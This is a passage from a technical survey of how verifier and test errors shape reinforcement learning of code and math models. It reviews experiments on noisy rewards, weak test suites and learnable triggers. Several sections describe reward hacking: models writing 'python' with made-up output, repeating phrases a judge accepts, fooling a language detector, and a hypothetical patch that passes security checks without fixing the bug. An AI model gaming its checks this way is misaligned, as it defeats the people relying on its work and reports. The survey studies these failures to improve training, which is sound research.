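*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its chance of occurring depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if that chance depends on some other property of the question or the answer.

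Random errors have a simple average effect. As before, let the tests accept a share f of wrong answers and reject a share r of correct ones, so that J = 1 − f − r. A wrong rollout then earns f on average, and a correct one earns 1 − r, which equals f + J. If a share p of the group is correct, the group's average reward is f + Jp, the same formula as for a benchmark score. Subtracting this average gives

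correct rollout: (f + J) − (f + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong rollout: f − (f + Jp) = −Jp.

With perfect tests the two results would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply both by J. The separate f cancels out, as it does when two models' scores are compared. For three correct rollouts in eight and J = 0.8, the average signal shrinks from +0.625 and −0.375 to +0.5 and −0.3, but it still points the right way. (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) presents ways to correct rewards for known or estimated error rates.)

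This result is exact for Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the average. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and errors change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by

J / √(q(1 − q)), where q = f + Jp

is the share of answers that pass. The formula treats the group as large.

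The division makes the type of error matter. Take a task that the model solves 10% of the time. With perfect tests, the difference in advantage is 3.33. It falls to 2.95 if the tests reject 20% of correct answers, and to 1.78 if they accept 20% of wrong answers, although J is 0.8 in both cases. False passes do more damage here because most answers to a hard task are wrong, so more answers can be falsely passed than falsely rejected. On a task that the model solves 90% of the time, the figures are reversed, with 1.78 for the false rejections and 2.95 for the false passes.

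### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad and colleagues use this difference to predict how the share of wrong answers changes over training. If w is that share and η is the learning rate, their equation for a single question is

dw/dt = −η · J/√(q(1 − q)) · w²(1 − w)².

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and test errors affect only how fast this happens. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers eventually replace right ones. The equation applies only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, since training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

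False rejections slow the last stage of learning in particular. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the inverse square of training time, so doubling the training cuts it to a quarter. With any fixed rate of false rejections, doubling the training only cuts it in half.

To test the equation's prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks and reversed some of the verdicts at random. As predicted, accuracy on separate tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

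Gupta and Joshi report that training with erroneous verdicts led to final scores well below those from training with correct ones. Training with correct verdicts ended at 20.8. With J = 0.3, it ended at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and at 14.6 when most were false passes. The formula predicts that false passes do more harm when the model fails most of the tasks, as it did here, though a gap of 1.4 points is small. The theory allows unlimited time to catch up with the clean run, but this training lasted only two passes through the data.

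Longer training doesn't always help, either. Many training set-ups penalize moving far from the original model. Gupta and Joshi note that in Rad and colleagues' analysis, accuracy under this penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so errors lower it however long training runs.

### Errors that affect a whole group

Because J is an average, two kinds of random error with the same J can have different effects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four kinds of random error on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the fraction that pass. The model wrote 16 rollouts per problem, and a random process then reversed some of the test results, drawing new errors each time training returned to a problem. The table shows the best score each model reached on 90 validation problems, graded with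 the correct test results.

| What each random decision reverses, at a rate of 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct results) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all 16 rollouts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all 16 rollouts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One result for one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected separate rollouts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered it by 1.4 points or less. Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

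Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group errors in more detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each error rate. They averaged two evaluations from late in training to avoid picking each run's luckiest result. The clean runs averaged 0.890. Scores fell by less than one point at error rates up to 20%, by about two points at 30%, and by 8.4 points at 40%. However, the uncertainty is larger than the small losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

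The mathematics helps explain why models tolerate whole-group errors. Reversing every result in a group changes each reward from x to 1 − x, which reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. At an error rate of 20%, one group in five pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction and the other four push it in the right one. The average advantage is therefore 60% of its error-free value, which matches J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.2.

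Errors that reverse individual rollouts are harder to average out than errors that reverse a whole group. At an error rate of 10%, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one reversed rollout, whereas whole-group errors affect only 10% of groups. Whole-group errors also cannot create a difference between rollouts that all got the same result. If all 16 programs fail every test, reversing the results makes them all pass, and the advantages are still zero. Reversing only one rollout would give that wrong program a large positive advantage.

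Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of false passes and false rejections separately, but this experiment can't show which is worse. For each group of rollouts, they decided at random whether to reject all passing results and, separately, whether to accept all failing ones. If either error occurs alone, every rollout in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the training signal practically unchanged.

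At an error rate of 50%, J is zero, and the test results carry no information on average, but the best scores still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The random errors did not affect a separate penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn to format its code properly. Some of the improvement at lower error rates may also come from better formatting.

### Why some models tolerate more errors

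An error rate that does little harm to one model can make another collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% of the questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% affected, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate, where J is 0.4.

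Lv and colleagues trained with PPO, an older method that gets its baseline from a second model instead of the group average, so the derivation above doesn't apply exactly. But the use of PPO can't explain why two models both trained with it behaved so differently.

Another experiment suggests that Qwen models can improve on this benchmark with almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

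Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Another explanation is that limiting the size of each update happens to strengthen the model's existing habits. Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen2.5 model, but the same doubt applies to their result. If a model improves even under random rewards, we can't learn much from it about how many errors a reward can contain before training stops working.

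Training settings matter as well. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that independent random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They had left out the usual limit on update size, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. A tolerance of 20% or 40% found in one of these experiments may not hold for another model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

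A model can learn to cause systematic test errors but not random ones, because nothing in its answer affects whether a random error occurs. As it learns to cause systematic errors, the rates f and r change, so a value of J measured at the start of training may soon be out of date.

Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They added one error at a time to a correct checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Then they measured the models' true accuracy on 500 new questions.

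| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%. Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. The last two errors in the table both accept any answer that contains a particular word, but one left Qwen at 64.3% and the other left it unable to do the task.

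The models' answers show why. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote what looked like a Python program and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −033.054 instead of 79.637.

A third experiment varied how reliably the trigger worked. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not learn the trick, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a correct checker. At 80%, learning was much slower. Qwen's accuracy at first fell as if it would collapse, but began to recover after about 100 steps.

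### When a trigger takes over

All three results fit one condition: a model learns a trigger if it already produces it often enough, and if answers with the trigger pass more often than answers without it. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer containing the trigger. If a share a of the answers with the trigger are correct, and a share b of the others, the reward favours the trigger when

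a + (1 − a)s > b.

With s = 1, the left side is 1, so the trigger always earns at least as much reward as solving the problem. Once nearly all answers contain the trigger, they all pass and the advantages disappear. Accuracy then depends on what else the model does when it uses the trigger. "Certainly" is compatible with correct working, so training stalled at a middling accuracy. Answers with "Python" included invented output, so accuracy fell to almost zero.

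If the trigger works only half the time and answers containing it are almost never correct, the left side is about 0.5. That is more than an untrained model earns by working out the sum, since only about 20% of its answers are correct. But once more than 50% of ordinary answers are correct, they earn more reward than the trigger, and training discourages it. This would explain the slight delay.

An unreliable trigger also gives the model some incentive to be correct. Among answers that contain the trigger, all the correct ones pass and a share s of the wrong ones do, so J is 1 − s. J is 0 for a trigger that always works and 0.2 for one that works 80% of the time. A signal of 0.2 is weak, but it may have allowed Qwen to recover.

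Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between a plateau and a collapse with a measure called conditional advantage. They grade the answers with the correct checker, compute the advantages, and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means these answers are better than average. Because the measure uses the correct checker, it is the same whether the trigger works every time or half the time. It therefore can't explain why the unreliable trigger failed, although Gupta and Joshi cite it for that purpose.

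To test the measure, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. These four are typical.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

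The two phrases with a positive value appear in normal solutions to a sum, and both led to a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without giving an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same negative value but was half as common, and it disappeared. Correct solutions without the phrase probably spread faster. Once about 90% of those pass, a phrase that guarantees a pass adds very little reward.

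An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so the error had no effect on it. Other triggers are hard to produce reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range, the models usually exploited this only partly, and in most cases the error only slowed training.

These results mean that a low error rate at the start of training is weak evidence of safety. In another comparison, one checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right number, and another accepted them on one side only. The second checker accepted fewer wrong answers but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues think it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

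The experiments cover only one kind of arithmetic, with errors chosen by the researchers, and each error follows the same rule on all questions. Within that setting, the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, although the instruction-trained model sometimes collapsed where the others only plateaued.

Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses that no one added deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* in which 94.26% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept it. In another experiment, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved.

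Plesner and colleagues saw a milder case when they had a model predict the test results instead of running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Each judge had only one run, and they did not identify a particular trick the model being trained had learned.

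### False rejections that depend on the answer

A model can also learn to avoid a systematic false rejection, which usually makes this kind of error less harmful. Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject any answer containing the marker that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. The models stopped using the marker and scored within half a point of models trained without the error. The opposite rule, rejecting answers without the marker, lowered Qwen's score by half a point but OLMo's by almost nine.

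In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. The reward still favoured correct answers over wrong ones, so both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Avoidance works only if a model can reach an accepted answer. If a checker rejects every answer to some group of questions, the model gets no signal from them, however long it trains. In the pylint task described earlier, the tests require a function named `get_annotation` that the prompt never mentions. If every rollout in a group used a different name, the model would learn nothing from that group. If one of eight used the right name and passed, it would get an advantage of +2.65, mostly for guessing or remembering the name.

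Xu and colleagues measured how natural false rejections affect training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and Prime Verifier as the checker. They had two language models regrade the rollouts to count the checker's mistakes. On average, about 20% of rollouts were correct answers that the checker had rejected.

The mistakes did the most harm early on. Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, but regrading reduced this to 35%. So on 15% of the problems, the model had succeeded at least once but got no signal from it. Correct answers to these hard problems are still rare, so the model has little else to learn from.

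Xu and colleagues repaired the rewards by using a small model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 51.82 without the repair and 54.46 with it. The loss of 2.6 points is modest for so many mistakes, and is consistent with errors that weaken the reward signal without changing its direction. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of false rejections, because TinyV may also accept some wrong answers, and nobody has reported how often.

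### How the errors of real test suites differ

None of these studies added errors that closely resemble those of a real test suite. Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, and Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions. Egashira and colleagues added rules that were permanent but applied to every question the same way.

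Errors in real test suites are permanent and specific to one task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that weak tests accept the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Random false passes reward different programs on different occasions, so their effect tends to average out, whereas a gap in the tests rewards the same mistake throughout training.

In the median example, the tests with odd-length lists always accept both program A, which is correct, and program B, which gives a wrong answer for lists of even length. Suppose a model initially writes A 30% of the time, B 50% of the time and C, which fails the tests, 20% of the time. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. The model would therefore drift towards writing only B. Its pass rate would rise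 from 80% to 100% while its true accuracy fell from 30% towards zero.

That analysis treats each task separately, but a real model learns from all of them at once. Other tasks whose tests include even-length lists might move the model back towards program A. Unlike "python", program B also earns nothing on tasks that don't involve medians. This may partly explain why Zhang found no measurable loss of ability after training small models on MBPP's weak tests for 400 steps.

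Wrong answer keys are also permanent and specific to one question. Zhu and Kang took their false labels from a model's own mistakes and found that the damage grew steadily with the share of wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss averaged 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points when all the labels were meant to be wrong.

The danger is greater if many tasks have the same gap. Many of the security benchmarks discussed earlier accept any patch that stops the crash. If such a check were used as a reward, the model would be rewarded for raising an error just before the crash, whether or not the program still worked. This behavior would meet the conditions for a learnable trigger, because models already write such patches and the check accepts them across many tasks. It also looks much more like a real fix than "python" looks like arithmetic,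 so people reading the model's patches might take longer to notice it.

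## Training on weak tests compared with training on better ones

Researchers designed most of the test errors described in the last section. One can find out whether the flaws in real test suites do harm by training the same model twice on the same tasks, with the original tests as the reward in one run and better tests in the other. Rajan, who audited tests without training on them, called this comparison the natural next step.

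Zhang compared the two on short Python problems and found little or no harm from the weak tests. Three other groups, working with contest problems or software repositories, report that better tests produced a better model.

### Three tests per problem or a hundred

EvalPlus, the system that enlarged HumanEval's tests, also provides about 105 generated tests for each of 378 MBPP problems, which originally had about three each. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 250 of these problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the generated tests instead, with the same random seeds and settings.

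Each trained model then wrote eight programs for each of 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. All of these programs were graded with the extra tests, regardless of which tests the model had trained on.

Before the main runs, Zhang preregistered the division of the problems, the number and length of the runs, and the criterion for judging the result. Under that criterion, the original tests would count as acceptable if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more on the new problems.

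During training, the models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, because about 59% of their programs passed, compared with 50% in the other runs. On the new problems, they scored 0.20 points lower. At 95% confidence, the loss was at most 0.75 points, which meets the criterion. The extra reward therefore came mostly from easier grading and is weak evidence of greater ability.

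The limit of 0.75 points is less reassuring when compared with the gains from training, which were 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement, and the criterion would have allowed a loss of most of the improvement.

### What the original tests rewarded

The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests, about 15% of all rewarded programs. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang planned to read a sample of 24, but eight of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests, and a second sampling plan also failed. The final audit covered all 2,821 programs, with written rules for each problem.

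It found real bugs in 1,342 of them, or 47.6%. The others included correct programs that the extra tests rejected, programs that failed on inputs the problem doesn't allow, and programs that merely ran out of time. The figure had been 68.8% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang identified more failures that weren't the program's fault. The 47.6% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 36% to 61%, because the failures cluster in a few problems.

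So about 7% of the rewarded programs had confirmed bugs. If all the programs that the original tests rejected were wrong, the tests accepted roughly 9% of wrong programs, which gives a J of about 0.9. With that J, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts only slightly slower learning.

That equation assumes random errors, though, and the model could still have drifted towards wrong programs that always pass, as in the median example. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only wrong programs in those groups.

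Zhang found no such drift. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

The errors also existed before training. For 11 recurring wrong outputs, Zhang sampled programs from the models as they were before this training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In nine cases, the wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among those from the trained models. This suggests that the tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach them new ones.

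Zhang cites evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that a model that learns to cheat its reward can then misbehave more broadly. Zhang suggests that honest but incorrect attempts at a program may not have this effect because they involve no cheating. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Only one comparison hints that training on the original tests did harm. On the 47 new MBPP problems whose original tests had accepted a program that failed the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower, while on the other 81 there was almost no difference. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, five problems account for 60% of the gap, and one of the replications had the opposite result.

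### Predicting where wrong programs will earn rewards

Before training, Zhang used a check that took little compute to find which problems had weak tests. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang ran them on both the original tests and the extra ones. The problem's score was the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. If eight programs passed the original tests and two of those failed the extra tests, the score would be 25%.

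These scores predicted fairly well the share of programs rewarded in training that failed the extra tests. Across the 216 problems with enough data, the rank correlation between the score and that share was 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for difficulty. The check flagged 77 of the 250 training problems. On those, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

Sixteen programs are too few to find every gap in the tests. Training exposed gaps in 74 problems that had seemed to have none, although few rewarded programs passed because of them. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of the errors. Some of those repairs would have to be made to the extra tests, because the check finds disagreements between the two suites but doesn't show which one is wrong.

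The check also requires a second, better test suite. Anyone who has one could train on it directly, so the check is most useful when the better tests are too slow to run throughout training, or when someone can write them for only a few problems and needs to choose which problems.

### Two replications and the limits of the comparison

Zhang repeated the experiment with two more small models, after registering what would count as a successful replication.

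| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the check and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Rewarded programs failing the extra tests, flagged problems minus the others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of those failures with a confirmed bug | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The check worked for all three models, and for each one, many of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Llama's figure of 62.8% is the least certain because its programs received the least thorough audit. Llama's result on the new MBPP problems alone was also too imprecise to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

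Neither suite contains the other, and for 313 of the 378 MBPP problems they share no tests. About 1.25% of the programs rewarded under the extra tests in the main runs failed the original tests. When Zhang regraded the two replication models on the new problems with both suites combined, the difference between the two groups of models changed by at most about 0.1 points. The choice of grading tests therefore matters little here, but the experiment still compares two imperfect rewards.

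### Contest tests that rejected almost everything

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tests for CodeContests, the dataset used for AlphaCode. Many of the old tests were made by slightly changing known inputs at random, which can break a problem's rules. For example, a problem might list jobs, some of which must come before others, and ask for a possible order. If a random change makes two jobs depend on each other, no order is possible, and a correct program may crash. Even when the input is valid, several orders may be correct, but the grader has only one of them stored.

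They made the new tests as follows.

1. A language model reads the problem, considers what mistakes programmers might make, and writes a program that generates inputs. It also writes about 20 commands for running that program, covering small, large and special cases.
2. Another model writes a validator, which is a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. If an input fails, the first model gets the error message and revises its generator.
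3. A known correct solution produces the expected outputs.
4. A separate checking program decides whether an answer is right, which allows for problems with several correct answers.

Wang and colleagues compared the old and new tests on 1.72 million contest submissions already known to be right or wrong, covering 10,166 problems. The old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 of these problems. Only 67.1% of the old generated inputs passed the validators. The earlier estimate that this dataset had few false passes is consistent with the old tests rejecting so many correct submissions, because tests that reject nearly everything also reject wrong programs. The largest version of the new tests was accurate on nearly twice as many problems as the old tests.

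They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on worked examples before training it with DAPO, once on each set of tests. They evaluated the resulting models on recent LiveCodeBench problems, with 15 answers per problem.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Old tests | New tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 points |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 points |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 points |

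The scores have no error margins, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The choice of training problems also favoured the new tests, because Wang and colleagues selected problems on which those tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. They report using the same problems for both runs, but they did not select them for the accuracy of the old tests. Training on regenerated tests without this filter might produce smaller gains.

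The gain probably comes from recovering lost training data, because a model learns nothing from a problem whose tests reject every program.

### Contest tests that catch slow programs

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes HardTests, a collection of 26,600 contest problems with tests designed to catch programs that are correct but too slow. In one example, the task is to sum the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path separately is fast on a random tree, where the paths are short, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. Random tests are very unlikely to include such a tree.

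GPT-4o wrote ten small test inputs directly and wrote programs to generate larger random ones. If the answer had to be one of a few values, such as yes or no, it wrote a separate generator for each value so that the tests would cover them all. It also described flawed solutions a programmer might try and wrote generators for inputs that would make them fail.

The expected outputs came from up to eight human-written solutions per problem. He et al. required two solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs and kept only the inputs on which the two agreed.

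Using programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, He and colleagues compared HardTests with the tests from TACO, an older collection whose inputs a language model wrote directly. HardTests had the largest advantage on hard problems. On the easiest problems, about 95% of the programs each suite accepted were correct. On the hardest, the figure was 55.9% for HardTests and 17.8% for TACO. HardTests also rejected fewer correct programs, accepting an average of 92% of them compared with 79% for TACO.

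For this comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both collections. They used GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards and took the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run.

| Qwen3-4B | Solved on one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| After training on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| After training on HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

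The evaluation had only 105 problems, so the large difference in the last column is eight problems. On one attempt, the model trained on HardTests scored less than a point higher than the untrained model.

Another experiment on the same problems suggests that such differences are uncertain. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own answers, chosen in different ways. The model scored 36.0% on one attempt after training on answers that had passed the tests and 34.0% after training on answers that had failed. Training on a random mixture of the two gave a lower score than either, 32.8%. There is no obvious reason why adding correct answers should make a model worse, so a difference of a point or two may mean little here.

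### Stronger tests for repository tasks

*Arctic-SWE* tested stronger rewards on software repositories. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B examined 17,861 tasks from three public training sets. For each task, the agent wrote plausible wrong patches and ran the tests on them. It judged the tests too loose in 30.0% of the tasks. It also used correct patches that differed from the original fix, and judged the tests too restrictive in 17.6% of the tasks.

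One loose test was for an issue in Pillow, a Python image library, where inverting a black-and-white image caused an error. The only test that decided the reward called the function without checking its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received the full reward.

The same model then strengthened the loose tests. It could see the original fix, but every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The original fix had to pass the new tests, and the unrepaired code had to fail them. This produced 4,889 usable tasks, averaging about four or five added tests each. In some tasks the model only had to correct an existing test. For example, one test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which appears to check that a list has one item but passes for any list that isn't empty. The new version compares the list with its exact expected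 contents.

*Arctic-SWE* then compares two training runs of Qwen3.5-4B on these 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. After 200 steps, the model trained on the strengthened tests scored 59.1% on a 483-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The other model never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps.

This is the clearest evidence that weak tests can harm training, but it has several limits. It appears to rest on one run with each set of tests, since the paper reports using a single random seed for most of its comparisons. Every task in the experiment had tests already judged too loose, so the benefit of better tests would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of tasks. The researchers also didn't confirm that each strengthened suite catches the wrong patch that revealed the original suite's weakness. They added such a check only later and ran it on 20 tasks.

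Loose tests can also make the training system drop tasks too early. The system permanently removes a task once all eight rollouts on it pass, so eight wrong patches that pass loose tests can remove a task the model still can't solve. After 250 steps, 40.9% of the tasks had been removed in the run with the original tests, compared with 29.0% in the run with the stronger tests. The stronger tests may have helped partly by keeping useful tasks in training for longer, but the comparison can't separate this from the effect of rewarding fewer wrong patches.

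In another comparison, the two runs used different tasks. One trained on 7,500 tasks that the agent had accepted, some with rewritten issues, and the other on 7,500 tasks, most of which the agent had rejected. The run with accepted tasks scored higher at all five points of comparison. This time the better run also removed more tasks as solved, 35.3% compared with 23.8%. Success on the training tasks is a poor guide to which data is better, because tests that are too strict lower the solve rate and tests that are too loose inflate it.

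A model can still learn a great deal when trained on weak tests. The same 4-billion-parameter model reached 62.0% after training on the unaltered R2E-Gym collection, even though the agent judged 28% of the tests it examined there too loose. That run used different tasks and somewhat different settings, so its score can't be compared directly with the 59.1%. But it suggests that the choice of tasks and settings can matter as much as strengthening the tests.

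### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Model size | What the better tests mainly reduced | Advantage on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1.5 billion | False passes | 0.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 billion | False rejections | 0.7 to 2.6 points |
| He and colleagues | 4 billion | Both | 2.5 points on one attempt |
| *Arctic-SWE* | 4 billion | False passes | At least 3.6 points |

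The results disagree less when each loss is expressed as a share of the model's improvement. In *Arctic-SWE*, the model started at about 47% and gained nearly 12 points with the strengthened tests, so the 3.6 points lost to weak tests were about 30% of the improvement. Zhang's upper limit of 0.75 points is about a third of a much smaller improvement. Zhang's best estimate, 0.20 points, is closer to a tenth, but the data do not rule out a proportional loss as large as the one in *Arctic-SWE*.

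Length of training is the only explanation for the difference that these experiments tested directly. Zhang trained the two replication models again for 800 steps, with three runs per set of tests, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs still did not grow. The result is fairly strong for deepseek-coder, but for Llama the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The difference reported by He and colleagues appeared within 100 steps, so weak tests may matter even without long training.

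But the number of attempts per step differs between experiments. Zhang's counts imply 16 programs per step, or about 6,400 in a 400-step run. *Arctic-SWE* describes runs with 128 rollouts per step, which would make about 25,600 in the 200 steps it took to reach 59.1%. So even the 800-step runs may have been too short to show the same effect.

Difficulty is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by training on easy and hard problems separately with both kinds of tests. Work by He and colleagues did show that weak tests accept many more wrong programs on hard contest problems, where few correct programs compete with them. MBPP problems, by contrast, are short, and about half of the programs in Zhang's main runs were correct. However, Wang and colleagues trained on contest problems and saw the largest gain on new problems of medium difficulty, so the gain does not simply increase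 with difficulty.

The effect of model size is also untested, since no experiment trained small and large versions of the same model on both sets of tests. The gain from better tests doesn't increase steadily with size. The 32-billion-parameter model gained less than the 4-billion-parameter model in *Arctic-SWE*, though the tasks and tests were different.

The type of error can explain only part of the pattern. Removing false rejections gives a model more problems to learn from, which may account for the gains with CodeContests+. But Zhang and *Arctic-SWE* both mainly reduced false passes, and their results differed. How common the errors were may matter more. In *Arctic-SWE*, every task had tests judged too loose, whereas Zhang's check flagged fewer than a third of the problems. Nobody has varied this share while keeping everything else the same.

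Another untested possibility is that Zhang's extra tests were too flawed to show the benefit of removing false passes. The extra tests rejected buggy programs that the original tests accepted, but they also rejected correct ones, and the two effects may have partly cancelled out. A third set of runs, using the extra tests with their faults repaired, could settle this.

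## Duplicate tests and the weight of each test

The better suites in these training comparisons usually also contained more tests. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an extra test matters only if some program passes all the others and fails that one. Under partial credit, each extra test also reduces the weight of the others, so a test that repeats another changes the scores without checking anything new.

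### How a duplicate becomes a hidden weight

Suppose a suite has ten tests. Seven check behaviour A with slightly different inputs, and the other three check B, C and D, one test each. Program P gets only A right, while program Q gets only B, C and D right.

| Scoring | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, all ten tests | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Partial credit, one test per behaviour | 0.25 | 0.75 |
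| All-or-nothing, either suite | 0 | 0 |

With all ten tests, P looks more than twice as good as Q. After deduplication leaves one of the seven copies, Q looks three times as good as P. A counted seven times as much as B only because seven tests happened to check it, not because anyone decided it should.

Deduplication also reverses what GRPO reinforces. If P and Q are the only two rollouts in a group, P has an advantage of +1 and Q has −1 with the ten tests, and these values swap with the four tests. Their signs also flip if the group includes a third program that passes every test. The group's average is then 0.67 with either suite, and P is above it with ten tests and below it with four.

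Giving every behaviour the same weight, as the deduplicated scores do, is also a choice. If people use the program for A every day and rarely use options B, C and D, 0.70 may be the fairer score for P. But the number of tests is a poor guide to importance, since it often depends on how easy the tests were to write.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, exact duplicates of a test don't change a program's score if the test always produces the same result for the same program. But if the result varies between runs, each duplicate gives a correct program another chance to fail.

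### Duplicates of a faulty test

Now suppose one of the behaviours has a wrong expected output. Whether deduplication helps depends on which one.

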